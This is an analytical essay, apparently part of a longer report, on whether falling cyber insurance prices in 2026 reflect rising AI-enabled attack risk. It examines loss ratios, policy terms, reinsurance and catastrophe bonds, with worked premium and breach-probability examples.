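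Insurance may already be less profitable than it looks, because the loss ratio includes insurers' estimates of what they have yet to pay, and late claims could exceed those estimates. AM Best finds that claims are shifting towards lawsuits by third parties, which take longer to settle, according to Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Insurance Loss Ratios Rise as Pricing Cuts Erode Premium Growth* (2026). If claims for 2025 end up 15% higher than insurers have allowed for, the true loss ratio for that year is 61, not 53. The broker Lockton warns that losses from 2023 and 2024 could bring new price swings in 2027, though it expects a milder correction than in 2020, Insurance Times reports. Those two years looked especially profitable at the time, so new insurers may have entered the market because profits seemed higher than they were.

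Delay can't fully explain the falling prices, because the rise in the loss ratio was visible by mid-2026. It does explain why the October surge hasn't affected any published price.

Some insurers doubt that AI has raised their losses. Lauren Winchester, who leads cyber risk services at the insurer Travelers, says most ransomware groups haven't needed AI to find new ways in. Old remote-access systems and access bought from other criminals still work (Hinton, 2026, *Ransomware Crews Haven't Needed AI To Get In*). This is a fair reason not to add a separate charge for AI, but it doesn't justify cutting prices, because an insurer pays a claim whether or not the attacker used AI, and claims costs per dollar of premium were rising anyway.

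JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, says AI has raised cyber risk tenfold, but Sellers (2026), in *Dimon says AI cyber risk is up tenfold*, found no sign that cyber insurance prices reflected his warnings in early October. A tenfold rise in risk wouldn't require tenfold premiums, though. If the example firm's low-skill breaches became ten times as common, its insurer's expected claims would rise 88%, to about $10,100. A premium of about $14,500, 42% more than before, would cover those claims and expenses but leave no margin for years with unusually high claims.

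### Moody's warning and the insurers' reply

In a more measured warning, the rating agency Moody's thinks AI has so far strengthened existing methods, such as phishing and deepfakes, without creating new kinds of attack. But attackers can now search networks for weaknesses faster than defenders can patch them, which shortens some attacks from weeks to hours, as Recamara (2026) reports in *Cyber premiums are falling as AI attacks accelerate*. Moody's expects fully autonomous, self-adapting malware to be three to five years away, though it already sees early signs of autonomous attacks. Recamara also describes cyber losses gradually spreading into ordinary property and liability policies that weren't priced for them. A cyber loss ratio would miss these losses.

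Insurers and brokers told S&P Global that prices were still high enough to cover the risk. AM Best kept a stable outlook for the market as a whole in July because demand was strong and it expected cyber insurance to stay profitable, according to Risk & Insurance's *Global Cyber Insurance Market Holds Stable Outlook Despite Softening Rates* (2026).

The 2025 accounts support the insurers, since claims at 53% of premiums and expenses at 30% leave a profit in an ordinary year. But Moody's is warning about future losses, and one profitable year is weak evidence about those. The margin for absorbing a surge in losses is also shrinking. AM Best analyst Christopher Graham told Reinsurance News that price cuts were speeding up as losses rose, whereas the ransomware wave had raised prices immediately.

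S&P Global Ratings disagrees about the direction, and finds that US price cuts are slowing. It considers it more likely that insurers will raise rates gradually and stay profitable than that they will wait too long, lose money for several years, and then raise prices sharply and cut back cover, as in 2021. Marsh's flat US figure for the third quarter supports the claim that cuts were slowing, but S&P Global Ratings made its forecast before October. If the middle case above lasts, insurers have little time to adjust gradually.

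CRC Group's *2026 Cyber + Technology State of the Market at a Glance* lists events that could bring back high prices, including a large cloud outage and widespread financial fraud that uses AI. The November Microsoft outage seems too small to do this, since even the $700 million estimate of its insured cost is about 4% of a year's cyber premiums worldwide.

### Changing the terms instead of the price

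An insurer can respond to higher risk by covering less while leaving the premium unchanged. Raising the retention is particularly effective at reducing claims from low-skill breaches. After the fivefold rise, doubling the example firm's retention from $25,000 to $50,000 would cut the insurer's expected claims from $7,500 to $5,500, close to the $5,400 expected before the rise. The firm's expected uninsured cost would double to $4,000 a year. A rate index that didn't adjust for the retention would show no change.

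Until the autumn, though, terms had been loosening, and Marsh's clients could generally get lower deductibles, higher limits and broader cover as well as lower rates. Looser terms are also price cuts. If the example firm's retention fell to $10,000 at the same premium and the original breach rate, the insurer's expected claims would rise to $5,700, equivalent to a rate cut of about 5%. After the fivefold rise, the same lower retention would add 16% to the insurer's claims. S&P Global Ratings also describes insurers extending cover to outages at customers' suppliers, which makes it more likely that many policies will pay out for the same event.

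Fraud is the main exception. According to NAIC, standard cyber policies often exclude or tightly limit losses from deceived employees and fraudulent transfers, leaving them to a separate crime policy. This reduces cyber insurers' exposure to fraud, whether it began with a deepfake or an AI-written email, so a rise in fraud can cost companies a lot without much effect on cyber insurance prices.

Insurers can also respond by changing the security questions they ask. After 2021, they made certain controls a condition of cover. Marsh now reports closer scrutiny of risks linked to AI, suppliers, privacy and ransomware, but the questions may be out of date. *Cyberattack tactics are outpacing what renewal forms ask* (Sanjose, 2026) describes a shift in how ransomware gets in. An insurer that asks about email filters and backups, but not about how fast a company patches its internet-facing systems,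 would give a good rating to some of the companies most exposed to the autumn's attacks.

### Reinsurance and catastrophe bonds

Insurers pass much of their cyber risk to reinsurers, so reinsurance prices affect how cheaply insurers can sell cover. S&P Global Ratings finds that reinsurance is plentiful and that its terms have become moderately more favourable to insurers. It thinks reinsurers will largely determine whether the market corrects gradually or late.

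The most common reinsurance contract is a quota share, in which the reinsurer takes a fixed share of the premiums and the same share of the claims. Contracts that pay only for very large events are becoming more common. For an insurer with 10,000 example firms, the fivefold rise in low-skill attacks increases expected claims from $54 million to $75 million a year. With a 50% quota share, the reinsurer pays half of the extra $21 million. With a contract that pays only when a single event costs more than $50 million, the insurer pays all of the increase, because thousands of unconnected small breaches don't count as a single event. A stop-loss contract, which pays when the whole year's claims exceed a threshold, could cover some of it.

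Investors can take on the most extreme risk through catastrophe bonds. They earn a spread, which is interest above the safe rate, but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. In October, spreads on catastrophe bonds of all kinds were the lowest since 2017 (Evans, 2026, *Cat bond risk spreads fall to lowest level since 2017*). They fell further in November, despite a slight rise in the last week (Evans, 2026, *Cat bond risk spreads fall further in November*).

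These spreads barely measure cyber risk, because cyber bonds make up only 1.3% of the market and the average mostly reflects the price of natural disaster risk, such as hurricanes. By mid-July 2026 insurers had completed only one new cyber deal that year, a $35 million bond from Hannover Re that covers major cloud outages. S&P Global Ratings attributes the shortage to cheap reinsurance rather than reluctant investors.

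A better signal may come from Beazley's fifth cyber catastrophe bond, which the company began marketing in late November with a target of at least $200 million (Evans 2026, *Beazley returns with $200m target for fifth PoleStar Re cyber catastrophe bond*). The spread investors accept will be one of the first market prices for extreme cyber losses since the October surge. It will still be a poor guide to an ordinary company's chance of a phishing breach, because cyber bond investors prefer to cover rare, very large events rather than frequent small ones.

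### What a price can reveal about breach probability

An insurance price combines the breach rate, the cost of a breach, the policy terms, expenses and the insurer's margin, and outsiders usually see only the total. Expected claims of $5,400 could come from the example firm, with its 2% breach probability, or from a firm that has only low-skill breaches, at a rate of 0.154 a year, and so a breach probability of about 14%.

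Premiums could also stay the same despite a large rise in breaches. At a premium of $10,200, the insurer can cover its expenses and up to $7,130 in expected claims without losing money. If skilled breaches stay as they are, low-skill ones could become 4.3 times as common before claims reach that limit, raising the firm's breach probability from 2.0% to 6.7%. An insurer might accept the lost profit for a year to keep its customers.

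Customers usually accept one of the cheaper quotes, so market prices lean towards the more optimistic insurers. These prices also reflect only organisations that have cover, which are not a random sample. Insurers turn away some of the riskiest applicants, and only 10% to 20% of small and mid-sized businesses buy cyber cover, according to a Swiss Re estimate cited by NAIC.

A risk manager can learn more from insurance prices when the other factors that affect them are constant. If one insurer quotes two similar companies on the same day, with the same terms, most of the difference in price should reflect the insurer's view of their risk. But even that difference is weak evidence about low-skill attacks. Eliminating every low-skill breach at the example firm would cut its insurer's expected claims by only about 10%, so a 10% discount for better security could mean that the insurer expects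 no low-skill breaches or slightly fewer skilled ones.

A sustained rise in rates would be evidence that insurers expect higher losses, though rates could also rise because a bad hurricane season left insurers short of capital. A risk manager updating a breach probability would do better to ask the insurer or broker what claim frequency it assumes for each type of attack, and whether that has changed since October.
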